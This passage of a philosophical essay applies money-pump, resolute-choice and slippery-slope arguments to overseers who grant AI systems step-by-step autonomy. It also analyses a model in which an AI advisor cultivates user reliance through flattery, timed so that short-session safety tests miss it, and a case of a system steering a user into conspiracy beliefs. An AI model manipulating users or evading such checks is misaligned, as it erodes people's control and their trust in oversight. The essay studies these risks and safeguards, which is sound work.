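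The original overseer prefers the higher of two levels unless they are at least four apart. We assume that a refusal ends the climb permanently.

- At level 9 they would approve the move to level 10. At levels 8 and 7 they would also approve, knowing they would end up at 10, because it is at most three levels higher.
- At level 6, approval would lead to level 10, four levels up. They would refuse and stay at 6.
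- At levels 5, 4 and 3, approval would therefore lead only to level 6, so they would approve.
- At level 2, approval would lead to level 6, again four levels up, so they would refuse.
- At levels 1 and 0, approval would lead to level 2, so they would approve.

The overseer climbs to level 2 and stops. This is much better than ending at level 10, and it doesn't require the overseer to change any preferences.

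But the stopping point depends on where the ladder ends. If there were a level 11, the same reasoning would take the overseer to level 3. If there were also a level 12, they would refuse the first step, because approving it would eventually take them to level 4. The overseer's first decision would then depend on whether there is a level that they would never reach or want to reach. If nobody knows what the last level will be, which seems likely while AI systems keep improving, backward induction has no starting point.

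The reasoning also assumes that the overseer will stay rational after a mistake. To decide at level 2, they predict what they would do at levels 3, 4 and 5. But an overseer who got that far would already have ignored their own reasoning once, which gives a reason to doubt that they would stop at level 6. This is a standard objection to backward induction.

### Money pumps and repeated proposals

Alex paid three dollars to get back the computer he started with, which makes his case a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses cases like this to argue that looping preferences are irrational, because they can lead a person to pay for something they could have kept for free. An obvious objection is that Alex could have foreseen the loss. If he knows all three offers in advance and refusing one ends the trading, he will swap computer C for B and stop there, because he can predict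 that a second trade would lead to the third.

Foresight no longer protects Alex if the seller is persistent. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) changed the rules so that a refused offer comes back at the next stage. There are three stages, and Alex knows that he will accept whatever offer comes last. Refusing an earlier offer would therefore only leave him one trade short of where he would otherwise finish, and he always prefers the result of the extra trade. He accepts all three offers and ends up with computer C and $97, as he foresaw.

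The same thing happens on the ladder if the overseer has ten meetings and the staff can resubmit any proposal the overseer refuses. At the tenth meeting, the overseer will approve whatever step is proposed. At the ninth, approving therefore means finishing two levels higher and refusing means finishing one level higher, and the overseer prefers the higher level. Every earlier meeting also comes down to a choice between two neighbouring levels, so the overseer approves all ten proposals and arrives at level 10. Foresight would have stopped the overseer at level 2 if a refusal ended the climb, but it doesn't help when the staff can resubmit. In real organisations, staff can resubmit a proposal as often as they like unless a rule prevents it.

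Rabinowicz's pump relies on people continuing to trust their own rationality after irrational choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) therefore built one that doesn't, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Suppose Alex owns computer A, which he prefers to B. A seller offers to let him keep A for a dollar, with no further offers. If he declines, the seller will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he declines that too, C. Alex knows he would take C at the last stage, because he prefers C to A. He would therefore take B at the stage before, because he prefers B to C. Paying the dollar now gets him A instead of B, so he pays to keep a computer he already owns.

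Philosophers disagree about what this proves. Gustafsson takes it to show that looping preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz accepts that people with such preferences are open to exploitation, but thinks we must also ask whether their preferences are well grounded. He compares them to someone who expects to be brainwashed and so distrusts the beliefs they will hold afterwards. A bookmaker could exploit that distrust with a series of bets, even though the distrust is sensible. Rabinowicz also argues that a person who sticks to a plan can't be money-pumped, though he doesn't think rationality requires sticking to one.

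### Adding up the small costs

The orthodox view implies that an overseer should record what each delegation takes away, including losses too small to affect that decision, and add them to the losses from earlier approvals. In the n² example, this would have been enough to keep the level from rising past 5.

Measuring such harms one step at a time can be very hard. Suppose the share of errors that staff miss rises from 3.7 to 4 per cent when the organisation moves up a level, the same small difference as in the self-torturer's record. By a standard calculation, a reviewer would need about 64,000 cases from each level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If ten such steps raised the share to 6.7 per cent, about 850 cases each from the bottom and top levels would be enough. Voorhoeve and Binmore recommended comparing distant levels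 because doing so prevents a shortcut in reasoning. Such comparisons also need far less data, but they require records from before the organisation started delegating.

A running total is less helpful when the risks are independent. If each approval carries a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, the total reaches 22 per cent after 50 approvals and 39 per cent after 100. An overseer might decide at the outset to stop at 20 per cent. But if nothing has gone wrong by that point, the next approval is no riskier than the first, and an overseer who weighs only future consequences has no more reason to refuse it.

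## The view that an overseer needs a plan and the resolve to keep it

An overseer who decided at the outset to stop at a 20 per cent chance of disaster can appeal to that decision. Quinn thought this could be enough. He advised the self-torturer to pick an acceptable setting in advance and stop there, even though he will then prefer the next setting up. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* quotes the principle behind this advice: a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the later facts, including facts about the person's own preferences. Suppose the man plans to stop at setting 300, knowing that once he is there he will prefer 301. When he does prefer it, he has learned nothing new, so he has no good reason to revise the plan.

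To hold this view, Quinn had to reject the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which forbids people to pass up something they would prefer, all things considered. He replaced it with a theory that requires some resoluteness, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when a later step, taken alone, looks better.

### Myopic, foresighted and resolute choice

Edward McClennen developed the idea in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In the chapter *Connections*, he presents resolute choice as a practical solution for people who evaluate options in ways that conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. He credits the distinction between myopic and foresighted choice to an article by the economist Strotz.

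An example from Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) shows how the three methods differ. A worker on a coffee break would most like to watch one episode of a television show and then get back to work, but she would rather watch none than two. Once the first episode ends, though, she will want to watch a second rather than stop, and afterwards she will wish she had stopped at one.

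A myopic worker watches both episodes. A foresighted worker predicts that she would watch the second after the first, so she chooses between two episodes and none, and doesn't turn the television on. A resolute worker decides to watch one episode and stops after it. The foresighted worker ends up with a boring coffee break, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

The three methods also give different results for the overseer on the autonomy ladder, whose preferences loop but never change. Myopic choice leads to level 10. Foresighted choice leads to level 2 if a refusal ends the climb, but to level 10 if there are ten meetings and the staff can resubmit. An overseer who plans to stop at level 3 and keeps to the plan ends up there under either set of rules, and prefers it to level 2 or level 10.

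### Why keep a plan one would rather drop?

Resolute people do better, but this doesn't yet show that it is rational to be resolute when the plan calls for a refusal. David Gauthier tried to show that it is, using an example from Hume that Thoma retells. Two farmers would both gain from helping each other with the harvest. Farmer A's field ripens first, so farmer B would have to help before getting anything back. Once A's crop is in, A gains nothing by returning the favour. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. They would do better if A could sincerely promise to help, but A can promise sincerely only if A will see a reason to keep the promise when the time comes.

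Gauthier concluded that people should choose the way of deliberating that best serves their preferences, instead of judging each action separately by that standard. They should then follow it even when another action would serve them better at that moment. In a passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, he added that a person should keep a commitment only if they expect to do better by keeping it than they would have done with no commitment at all.

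An overseer at level 3 who planned to stop there can apply this test. Without a plan, they would have ended at level 10 or level 2. They prefer level 3 to both, so they should keep the plan. The test is less useful for judging whether the plan was good. A foresighted overseer who had planned to stop at level 5 would also pass, because they prefer level 5 to level 2, even though they prefer level 0 to level 5.

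McClennen thinks resolve has an advantage over foresighted choice when the person likes its result at least as much at every stage, and more at some. The worker on her coffee break meets this condition, because even when she most wants a second episode, she would rather have watched one than none.

Thoma thinks both arguments fail for temptations like the worker's. If the best way of deliberating is the one that best serves a person's preferences, it changes when the preferences do. After the first episode, the worker would most like a way of deliberating that allows a single exception, right now. McClennen treats her earlier and later selves as partners who both gain from cooperating, but the later self never agreed to the deal. Thoma compares her to a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of the field, hoping for help in return. The farmer might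 help out of kindness, but self-interest doesn't require it.

The first objection doesn't apply directly, because the ladder's overseer has constant preferences. But the loop creates a similar difficulty. Whichever level a plan stops at, the overseer prefers some other level, so no plan is best. This doesn't undermine Gauthier's condition, which compares keeping the plan only with having had none. The second objection may be more serious for an organisation than for a person. The director who has to enforce a limit on AI autonomy may be a different person from the one who set it, whereas it is odd to describe someone's later self as a stranger who never agreed to the plan.

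### Planning and regret

Michael Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* starts from how people use plans in ordinary life. They settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in over time, and use them to coordinate with others and with themselves. Plans can do this only if people don't constantly reconsider them.

His example in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) is a person who enjoys wine with dinner but also wants to work afterwards. One glass is compatible with both, but a second spoils the evening's work, so the person adopts a policy of having one. In the middle of dinner, they would rather have a second glass just this once, although they still prefer regularly having one glass to regularly having two. The overseer is in much the same position, since they prefer level 4 to level 3 but would rather stop at level 3 than approve every such step.

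Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favour of following a policy you have adopted, as long as you don't distrust the way you adopted it. But the presumption is weak, and a clear present preference for something else normally overrides it. He calls following a policy regardless "policy worship". The prospect of regret, however, can outweigh such a preference. The notes for a philosophy course on MIT OpenCourseWare give his no-regret condition in two parts: you would be glad at the end of the plan if you kept to the resolution, and you would regret abandoning it. The diner meets both. According to Bratman, so does the self-torturer, because sticking to his original plan is his best chance of staying off the slope to unbearable pain.

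According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman suggests in later work that a person whose plan conflicts with their present preferences may be under rational pressure to change the preferences. An overseer who followed this suggestion would try to stop wanting level 4, instead of wanting it and refusing it. Quinn would probably have objected, as he did to telling the self-torturer to change his preferences.

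### The toxin puzzle

Resolve can seem to justify too much. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner shows at midnight tonight that you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning. Once he has paid, you may change your mind and keep the money without drinking. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis, or a penalty that would force you to drink.

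Most people would accept a day's illness for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or you won't, and drinking will affect only your health. You know this now, so you can't seriously expect to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka concludes that reasons for action constrain our intentions much as evidence constrains our beliefs, so you can't form an intention at will just because someone offers to pay for it.

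Gauthier and McClennen accept that a rational person could win the million by intending to drink the toxin, and should then drink it. On their view, the best way of deliberating lets people form such valuable intentions, which it can do only if they carry them out. Quinn's principle seems to lead to the same conclusion, because a plan to drink the toxin would have anticipated every later fact. Many philosophers find this absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should resist the next setting, but there is no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin.

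An overseer could face a similar situation. Suppose an insurer offers a company a large discount in January if its overseer sincerely intends to switch off a useful AI system for all of December. The shutdown will serve no purpose, and the company keeps the discount whether or not the overseer follows through. A theory that required the shutdown would be a poor guide to oversight, because it couldn't distinguish a pointless commitment from one that protects people.

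Bratman's no-regret condition can distinguish the two cases. If you don't drink the toxin, you will be a healthy millionaire with nothing to regret, whereas an overseer who abandons a limit on autonomy and ends up at level 10 will have a great deal to regret.

### Stopping one level later than planned

White recounts a case from Tenenbaum and Raffman in which someone plans to stop at setting 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at setting 26. She prefers 26 to 25, and she has avoided the agony of the higher settings. The no-regret condition doesn't explain what was irrational about her choice, since she has nothing to regret. Similarly, an overseer who planned to stop at level 3 but stopped at level 4 would prefer the result to the plan.

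Bratman could answer that she had no good reason to expect to stop at 26. Whatever persuaded her to leave 25 will be just as persuasive at 26, so she should have predicted that she would continue. This is a good answer if she is likely to continue. But the case for resolve then depends on a prediction about how often one exception leads to another, and an overseer with a long record of granting single exceptions and then stopping could reasonably dispute that prediction.

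Portmore's example is Quintin, who resolved to stop at setting 50, has arrived there, and is tempted by the money at 51. Portmore thinks Quintin shouldn't go to 51 even if he would certainly stop there. People make resolutions to withstand temptations they foresee. If a resolution was permissible when they made it and nothing relevant has changed, they have decisive reason not to let the temptation it was meant to withstand make them reconsider it.

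Portmore's view has a rather strange consequence. Portmore grants that Quintin would, by his own preferences, be better off at setting 51. If Quintin could take a pill that would cause him to move there, by accident or even by making him reconsider, Portmore says he should take it. But Portmore also says Quintin must not get there by reopening the question himself. Anyone who thinks an extra step is wrong only because of its effect on the outcome will find it hard to accept that so much depends on how Quintin comes to take it.

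The principle is still useful because it separates reasons for reopening a plan from reasons for keeping it closed. If the staff ask an overseer to go from level 3 to level 4 because it would save time, they are giving the very reason the limit was meant to withstand. If they have found a way to restore lost control quickly, something relevant has changed. A change in priorities can also be a reason to reopen a plan. Andreou describes a student who booked a yoga retreat knowing that, when the week came, she would want to spend it on her dissertation. Portmore agrees that she may cancel if, by then, finishing the dissertation really matters more to her. He thinks she should go if she still cares more about avoiding burnout and merely feels inclined to work.

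Other philosophers deny that having made a plan is itself a reason to keep it. As Thoma explains, *time-slice rationality*, which Brian Hedden defended in a 2015 book, holds that all the requirements of rationality concern how a person's attitudes fit together at a single time. On this view, an overseer at level 3 should consider what they want and believe now. Letting their earlier decision to stop there settle the matter would give control to what Thoma's earlier work calls "the dead hand of the past".

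A believer in time-slice rationality can still recommend limits on AI autonomy, as long as those limits work through present incentives or remove options. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he did not trust himself to resist the Sirens. People who fail to save for retirement can sign up for automatic deductions with a penalty for early withdrawal. An overseer at level 0 could likewise make approvals beyond level 3 impossible, or at least attach a heavy penalty to them. But such a lock also prevents the overseer from responding to good new reasons, which a resolute person could still consider.

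Tenenbaum rejects special rules for plans on different grounds. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post about his book, he argues that the supposed requirements on intentions about the future are either spurious or follow from the ordinary requirement to take the means to one's ends, applied to actions that extend over time.

### The overseer who never made a plan

White's more basic objection is that plan-based theories can't explain the mistake of a self-torturer who never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but he takes the money each week and ends up at setting 1,000. He has certainly gone wrong, but without breaking any resolution.

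A defender of plans might say that the man's mistake was failing to make one. White replies by imagining a second man who also makes no plan but stops in time. We can perhaps criticise the second man for carelessness, but he has avoided the first man's main error, so that error can't be the lack of a plan. An organisation that drifted to level 10 without ever setting a limit would be in the first man's position, and its drift would not count as a mistake under a theory that faults only broken limits.

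White proposes to judge each step by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not anyone adopted them. The self-torturer may move from one setting to the next only if such a plan could have included that move. A plan to go to setting 1,000 would have been crazy, so he has to stop at some point before it.

The rule applies only if, at the earlier time, the person knew enough about their future circumstances to plan for them, and some of the possible plans were unreasonable. The person must also know this, or be in a position where they should. The rule does not apply if something relevant has since changed in a way they could not reasonably have foreseen.

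These conditions matter for AI because an overseer who starts delegating today may have little idea what AI systems will be able to do in two years. White allows that a general plan needs less foresight than a detailed one. People can plan to take a holiday next summer without knowing where they will go. Similarly, an overseer might plan to stay able to take back the purchasing within a week, without knowing which system will be doing it.

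This view may seem to commit the sunk-cost fallacy, which is letting unrecoverable costs influence a decision. The overseer at level 3 can't go back to level 0, so it may seem that level 0 shouldn't matter. White answers with the example of a minor promise to buy milk on the way home. If the nearby shop closed early, you could break the promise with a clear conscience. But if it closed because you went for a beer first, you should walk to the late-night market, even though the market is no farther away than in the first case. You have to answer for the whole evening, and you could never have justified a plan to have the beer and go home without the milk.

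White likewise thinks the self-torturer at setting 399 should see his next move as part of going from 0 to 400, and should be able to defend the whole progression. If an organisation let its staff forget how to do the purchasing by hand, and later gave their lack of skill as its reason for delegating more, it would also have to answer for the whole sequence.

### Finding a place to stop

The plan needs a stopping point, whether it is real or hypothetical. White borrows a rule from Erik Carlson, who proposed that the self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting he prefers to *every* lower setting. On the ladder that is level 3, because the overseer prefers it to levels 0, 1 and 2, and every level from 4 up is worse than level 0.

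Sometimes a person can't say which of two settings they prefer. Carlson suggests comparing only settings that are further apart, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on, with gaps just wide enough to show a clear reversal of preference. If the self-torturer definitely prefers setting 300 to every lower setting on this list, but definitely likes setting 350 less than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300.

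Unlike backward induction, Carlson's rule gives the same answer however many levels are added to the top of the ladder, because it compares each level only with those below it. But the answer depends on the starting level. Suppose the organisation reaches level 3, holds a review, and makes a new plan that ignores the levels below. Among levels 3 to 10, level 6 is the highest that the overseer prefers to all the lower ones. A new plan at level 6 leads to level 9, and another leads to level 10. An overseer who plans carefully four times, always starting from the current arrangement, therefore ends up where the myopic overseer did. White's rule guards against this by giving priority to the plan that covers the longest period for which the person could have planned.

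Thoma (in the 2024 work on Andreou) draws on a different rule, which Miller introduced in 1980 in the theory of tournaments. Option A *covers* option B if the person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything they prefer B to. The *uncovered-choice rule* forbids choosing a covered option. There is little reason to choose B, since A beats it directly and does at least as well against every other option.

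Alex, for example, prefers keeping computer C and $100 to ending up with computer C and $97. The only option he likes less than computer C and $97 is computer A and $98, and he also prefers computer C and $100 to that. Keeping his money therefore covers being pumped, so under the rule he may not end up with $97.

The same check on the ladder gives the following results.

| Level | The overseer prefers it to levels | Levels that cover it |
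|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–10 | none |
| 1 | 0, 5–10 | none |
| 2 | 0, 1, 6–10 | none |
| 3 | 0–2, 7–10 | none |
| 4 | 1–3, 8–10 | none |
| 5 | 2–4, 9, 10 | none |
| 6 | 3–5, 10 | none |
| 7 | 4–6 | 0 |
| 8 | 5–7 | 0, 1 |
| 9 | 6–8 | 0–2 |
| 10 | 7–9 | 0–3 |

The rule forbids stopping at level 7, for example, because level 0 covers it. The overseer prefers level 7 only to levels 4, 5 and 6, and prefers level 0 to level 7 and to each of those three.

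Level 6 survives because no other level covers it. The overseer prefers level 6 to level 3, so a level that covered level 6 would have to be preferred to both. The overseer prefers six levels to level 6, namely 0, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, but prefers level 3 to each of them.

The rule therefore permits levels 0 to 6 and forbids levels 7 to 10. Adding levels above 10 would not change this, because level 0 would cover them too. The rule would also help an overseer who had gone past level 3 by mistake, since they would still have a reason to stop by level 6.

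The rule has to apply to the series as a whole. If an overseer at level 6 applied it only to levels 6 and 7, they would choose level 7, because they prefer it to level 6. Someone who accepts time-slice rationality will object to judging the whole series. Thoma thinks the rule makes refusing a preferred step less odd than it sounds, because even in a single choice among all eleven levels, the overseer would have to pick one level while preferring another.

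Some rules for looping preferences allow the worst outcomes. Thoma contrasts the rule above with a looser one that Schwartz proposed in 1972. Schwartz's rule permits every option in a loop, provided that no option outside the loop is at least as good as all of them. All eleven levels belong to one loop, so his rule would allow the overseer to stop at level 10.

The uncovered-choice rule is also only as good as the comparisons that go into it. The ladder has 55 pairs of levels, and a real overseer would have to judge arrangements that nobody has tried. Thoma herself argues that preferences can misrepresent what a person cares about, because people form them by weighing many considerations and can do so badly. An overseer who undervalued control in a few comparisons might get a range that extends too far up the ladder.

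Even with perfect comparisons, seven very different levels remain permitted, including levels 4, 5 and 6, each of which the overseer likes less than level 0. The range narrows to levels 1, 2 and 3 if the overseer may stop only at what Portmore calls preferred stopping points, which a person prefers to both the start and the very end. But this gives the starting point a special status that Andreou considers arbitrary. Carlson's rule selects only level 3, and it also relies on comparisons with what came before.

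So someone still has to choose a level, and may have to defend it to a team that would have chosen the next one up. White thinks the best advice for the self-torturer may be to pick a setting from the acceptable range more or less at random. A regulator would find it hard to publicly defend choosing that way, but it could fix the limit before the first application arrives. It could then tell a disappointed applicant that the limit was set before anyone applied, which is a better answer than saying it had to stop somewhere. Bratman left open whether his arguments about a person's own policies also apply to the policies of a group or institution.

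## The view that each approval changes the person who gives the next

A plan to stop at level 3 works only if whoever reaches level 3 still sees a reason to stop there. This was safe to assume in the examples so far, because the self-torturer's attitude to money and pain never changes and the overseer on the ladder makes the same comparisons at every level. But people who delegate work often change. They get used to the new arrangement, lose practice at the old one, and may come to see less checking as normal.

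A different overseer on the same ladder always wants to be two levels higher than they are now, and likes other levels less the further they are from that target. At level 0 the target is level 2, so they prefer levels 1, 2 and 3 to level 0, but prefer level 0 to everything from level 5 up. They approve the move to level 1 because it brings them closer to the target. Once they are used to level 1, the target becomes level 3, so they approve the next move too, and continue this way to level 10.

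This overseer's preferences never loop. At every level they could rank all eleven levels, with some ties, and each approval was correct by the ranking they had at the time, so an orthodox theorist wouldn't find a mistaken comparison. The rankings conflict only across different times. At level 0 the overseer ranks level 10 last, but by level 10 they rank level 0 last.

Bratman's defence of plans doesn't help here either, because it relies on the prospect of regret. If this overseer set a limit at level 3, abandoned it and ended up at level 10, they would not regret it.

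### A model of growing reliance

Oberman, whose driver gradually stopped checking an assistant's directions, built a mathematical model of that process. In the model, an advisor that can only talk sends a person one message per round. The person's reliance, ε, is a number between 0 and 1. With probability ε they do what the message directs, and with probability 1 − ε they do what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes from round t to the next according to this equation:

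εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

δ is the share of reliance that fades in a round, and η is how strongly the message builds reliance. The factor 1 − εₜ is how much further reliance can grow. If η is 0.1 and nothing fades, two such messages take reliance from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19, because the second adds a tenth of the remaining 0.90. If 5 per cent fades each round, reliance levels off at two thirds.

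The advisor's reward is the rating the user gives each message. It can *answer*, giving the most useful reply and building no reliance, or *cultivate*, sending a message that is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful, which lowers the current rating by c. Cultivating can still increase its total reward, because users who rely on the advisor second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher. An increase in reliance from 0 to 1 would add α to every later rating.

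Cultivating is therefore an investment, and whether it pays depends on how much later ratings count. The discount factor γ is the weight of a rating in the next round compared with one now. Oberman shows that it is best always to answer if γ is no higher than this patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's example α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and nothing fades, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 is above it. Its first cultivating message loses 0.1 immediately but raises every later rating by 0.01. If the relationship never ends, those increases have a present value of 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, almost twice the loss. Later cultivating messages are worth less because reliance has less room to grow. The best policy is to cultivate for 64 rounds, which raises reliance to about 0.47, and then stop cultivating and just answer.

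If the relationship consists of separate sessions and reliance returns to zero after each one, the first message in a 15-round session can raise only 14 later ratings. Those increases are worth 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost by sending it. In a 16-round session they are worth 0.102. The best policy therefore cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones, although the advisor and its reward are the same. A safety test that used only short sessions would not detect the behaviour.

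The effect just past this threshold is tiny. In a 16-round session, cultivating reliance is worthwhile only once, so reliance reaches 1 per cent. In a 100-round session, it is worthwhile for the first 54 rounds, which raises reliance to about 42 per cent.

Growing reliance is a problem for the resolute overseer too. Suppose they plan to stop at level 3, but the AI system they consult keeps recommending level 4. If their reliance is 0.47, then in the model they have a 47 per cent chance of following each recommendation, whatever they had planned. Their chance of refusing five times in a row is about 4 per cent.

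### What a check, a cap and a reset guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure for themselves whatever the advisor says. In the example, the person chooses each round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Without the advisor, they would always do the hard task. If their reliance is ε, they can guarantee themselves an average of only 1 − ε per round. This is true even if the advisor always recommends the hard task, because the person couldn't fully resist if the advice changed.

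A single check before deployment might confirm that people currently ignore the advisor, but their reliance could rise afterwards. Oberman proves that however low reliance is at the time of the check, a sufficiently patient advisor can eventually cause a loss greater than any limit people set, short of total loss. Another safeguard could be a rule that forbids any message from shifting behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message would pass, because reliance limits a message's effect, and reliance could still keep rising. The rule fails for much the same reason as stepwise approval, since it compares each message with a baseline that earlier messages have moved.

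A cap keeps reliance below a fixed limit whatever happens in the conversation. With a cap of 0.05, the person in the example can guarantee at least 0.95 per round. But the advisor may still gain by cultivating reliance up to the cap, and a cap doesn't repair harm already done. In another of Oberman's examples, the world starts in a good state and the advisor keeps trying to push it into a bad one from which it can't return. With reliance at 0.05, the good state has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each round, but a less than 5 per cent chance of surviving 60 rounds.

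A periodic reset wipes the advisor's memory and returns reliance to a starting level. If that level is zero and the sessions are short enough, the advisor has no reason to cultivate. In the example, 15 rounds is short enough. But a reset doesn't limit how far reliance can rise within a session, and the safe length depends on how fast reliance grows. If η were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the advisor would gain from cultivating in sessions of only three rounds, and cultivating throughout a 15-round session could raise reliance to 77 per cent. A user who trusts the advisor from the start of each session would be even more exposed. Like a cap, a reset doesn't undo past harm.

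Both safeguards have drawbacks. A cap limits good advice along with bad, and a reset removes the memory that makes an assistant useful. The cap must also come from outside the relationship, but Oberman points out that the people who run institutions use AI themselves. It is an open question whether any cap could stay independent across a whole society.

The model leaves a lot out. The person either obeys a message or ignores it, and never uses it to form a different plan, as a driver might after inferring from a detour that there was traffic ahead. Reliance doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, so the model treats trust earned by the advisor the same as trust won by flattery. Skills never fade, so after a reset the person is as capable as on the first day. Real people can lose skills, and neither a cap nor a reset would prevent that. The person's goals don't change either, unlike those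 of the overseer whose target keeps moving. Oberman cites evidence of measurable deference from analyses of real conversations, but the numbers in the example are illustrative.

### Other ways one decision eases the next

One approval can make the next more likely even if nobody is trying to influence the overseer. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) examines how this happens in law, including cases where the two decisions are easy to tell apart.

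The first decision may make the second cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which any change needs 55 per cent support. Cameras with face recognition and permanent recordings are favoured by 42 per cent of voters, while 14 per cent want plain cameras without these features. Another 18 per cent think cameras cost too much, but would want to use them fully if they were already installed. The remaining 26 per cent oppose both steps. A proposal for the full system would fail with 42 per cent. Plain cameras pass with 56 per cent, and after the city has bought them, face recognition passes with 60 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the 14 per cent who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least.

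A single overseer with fixed, transitive preferences couldn't approve every step and then reject the outcome. If they prefer plain cameras to none, and the full system to plain cameras, they prefer the full system to none. But an organisation whose overseers change could reach an outcome that none of them endorses. One director might pay to connect an AI system to the company's accounts so that it can read invoices. The next director, who would never have paid for the connection, might then let the system pay the invoices too, since that costs nothing extra.

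A decision can also change attitudes. Someone who knows little about the drug peyote may reasonably take its illegality as evidence of danger. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when people have no firm views, trust the institution that made the decision, and think the question needs expertise. Many decisions about AI permissions probably fit that description. A new manager who finds that an agent already issues refunds may assume somebody looked into it.

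The manager may also misunderstand why the permission exists. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. People could conclude from them that the government may photograph drivers who break the law, or that it may record anything done in public. As people forget the original debate, the broader interpretation can replace the narrower one. A company might let an agent issue refunds because staff can reverse each one within a week, but years later its staff might remember only that the agent is allowed to move money.

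Small changes also meet little resistance. People save their limited time for big questions, and someone who fights a minor proposal risks looking like an extremist. Volokh says journalists are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series than the first. Judges likewise look harder at a precedent that stands apart than at one that closely resembles several others. On the ladder, the approvals of levels 1 to 6 would make level 7 look routine.

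Finally, a group's opinion can change because its membership changes. Volokh imagines a public that opposes a handgun ban by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. Gun owners are half the population and mostly oppose the ban, while most other people support it. A law that makes guns harder to buy then reduces the owners' share to 40 per cent. A majority of 53 per cent now supports the ban, although support within each group is unchanged. An office's opinion could change in the same way if the staff who can do the purchasing by hand retire and nobody else learns how.

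Volokh's percentages are invented, and he presents several of his claims about attitudes as conjectures. He thinks slippage is unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and always rank a compromise above the extreme they like less. He also notes that a first step can make the next one less likely. Of the six ways he lists that gun registration might lead to confiscation, he finds only two fairly plausible. An overseer who objects that level 4 might lead to level 10 should therefore be able to say what would push the organisation up, especially since fear of a later step can also make people reject a good first one. Volokh suggests that a firm legal barrier to the later step can make the first one safer to accept.

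### Whose endorsement counts?

Suppose the overseer with the moving target reaches level 10 and is happy there, though the same overseer at level 0 would have been horrified by it. The earlier and later selves might endorse different outcomes even if both knew all the facts.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same problem in AI systems guided by people's preferences. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Before any exposure, Bob wants the system never to show him any, even if he becomes a believer. But if he became one, he would want to see them all the time. If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at that moment, the first scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so over more than two rounds the system scores highest by converting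 him.

The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob is right because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers could apply to a change that most people would welcome.

**The earlier self.** Letting the original Bob decide would protect him from being converted. Oberman similarly takes the initial driver as the baseline. But the earlier self may be wrong and never get the chance to find out. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had at the start. If he approved of unhealthy thought patterns then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

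Circumstances can also shape starting preferences. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in a chapter of Sen and Williams' *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), calls preferences like the fox's *adaptive*, because people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. Staff who say they enjoy processing invoices by hand may feel that way partly because they have never had an alternative. If so, their preference for level 0 isn't a neutral standard for judging the other levels.

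Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people were content before it, but it made them want more than they could get, so they became less satisfied yet would not go back. If only total satisfaction mattered, they should have stayed as they were. Elster rejects that conclusion because he thinks their new wants may have been more truly their own, and that this can outweigh some loss of satisfaction.

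The overseer at level 10 has lived with both arrangements, and Elster gives more weight to the preferences of someone who knows both sides. But he distinguishes learning from habituation. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he would prefer the countryside again after moving home, he had merely got used to the city, but if his preference for the city would last, he has probably learned something. The test isn't perfect, because addiction can also change people's preferences permanently.

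The overseer with the moving target fails this test, because their preferences depend entirely on their current level. If they went back to level 0, they would want level 2 again. Nobody could tell in advance whether a real overseer would pass, and the rule against moving down would prevent anyone from finding out. That rule is also a reason for suspicion, because Elster thinks a preference is more likely to be adaptive when people have few options and happen to like one of them better than anything they can't have. Contentment at level 10 would be better evidence if the organisation could return to level 0 and chose not to. Even then, an overseer who has forgotten how the old arrangement worked no longer knows both arrangements.

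Always deferring to the latest self can leave a person with almost nothing. Elster recounts an example from the economist von Weizsäcker about someone who always wants more of whatever they have least of. They start with half a unit of one good and one and a half units of another. They accept a trade that raises the first good by half and cuts the second to a third of what it was. The second good is now scarcer, so they accept the same trade with the goods swapped. After these two trades they have exactly half of what they started with, and if they continue they will end up with almost nothing. Each trade after the first is an improvement by the preferences that the previous trade produced.

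The preface to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* argues more generally that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them. We then couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

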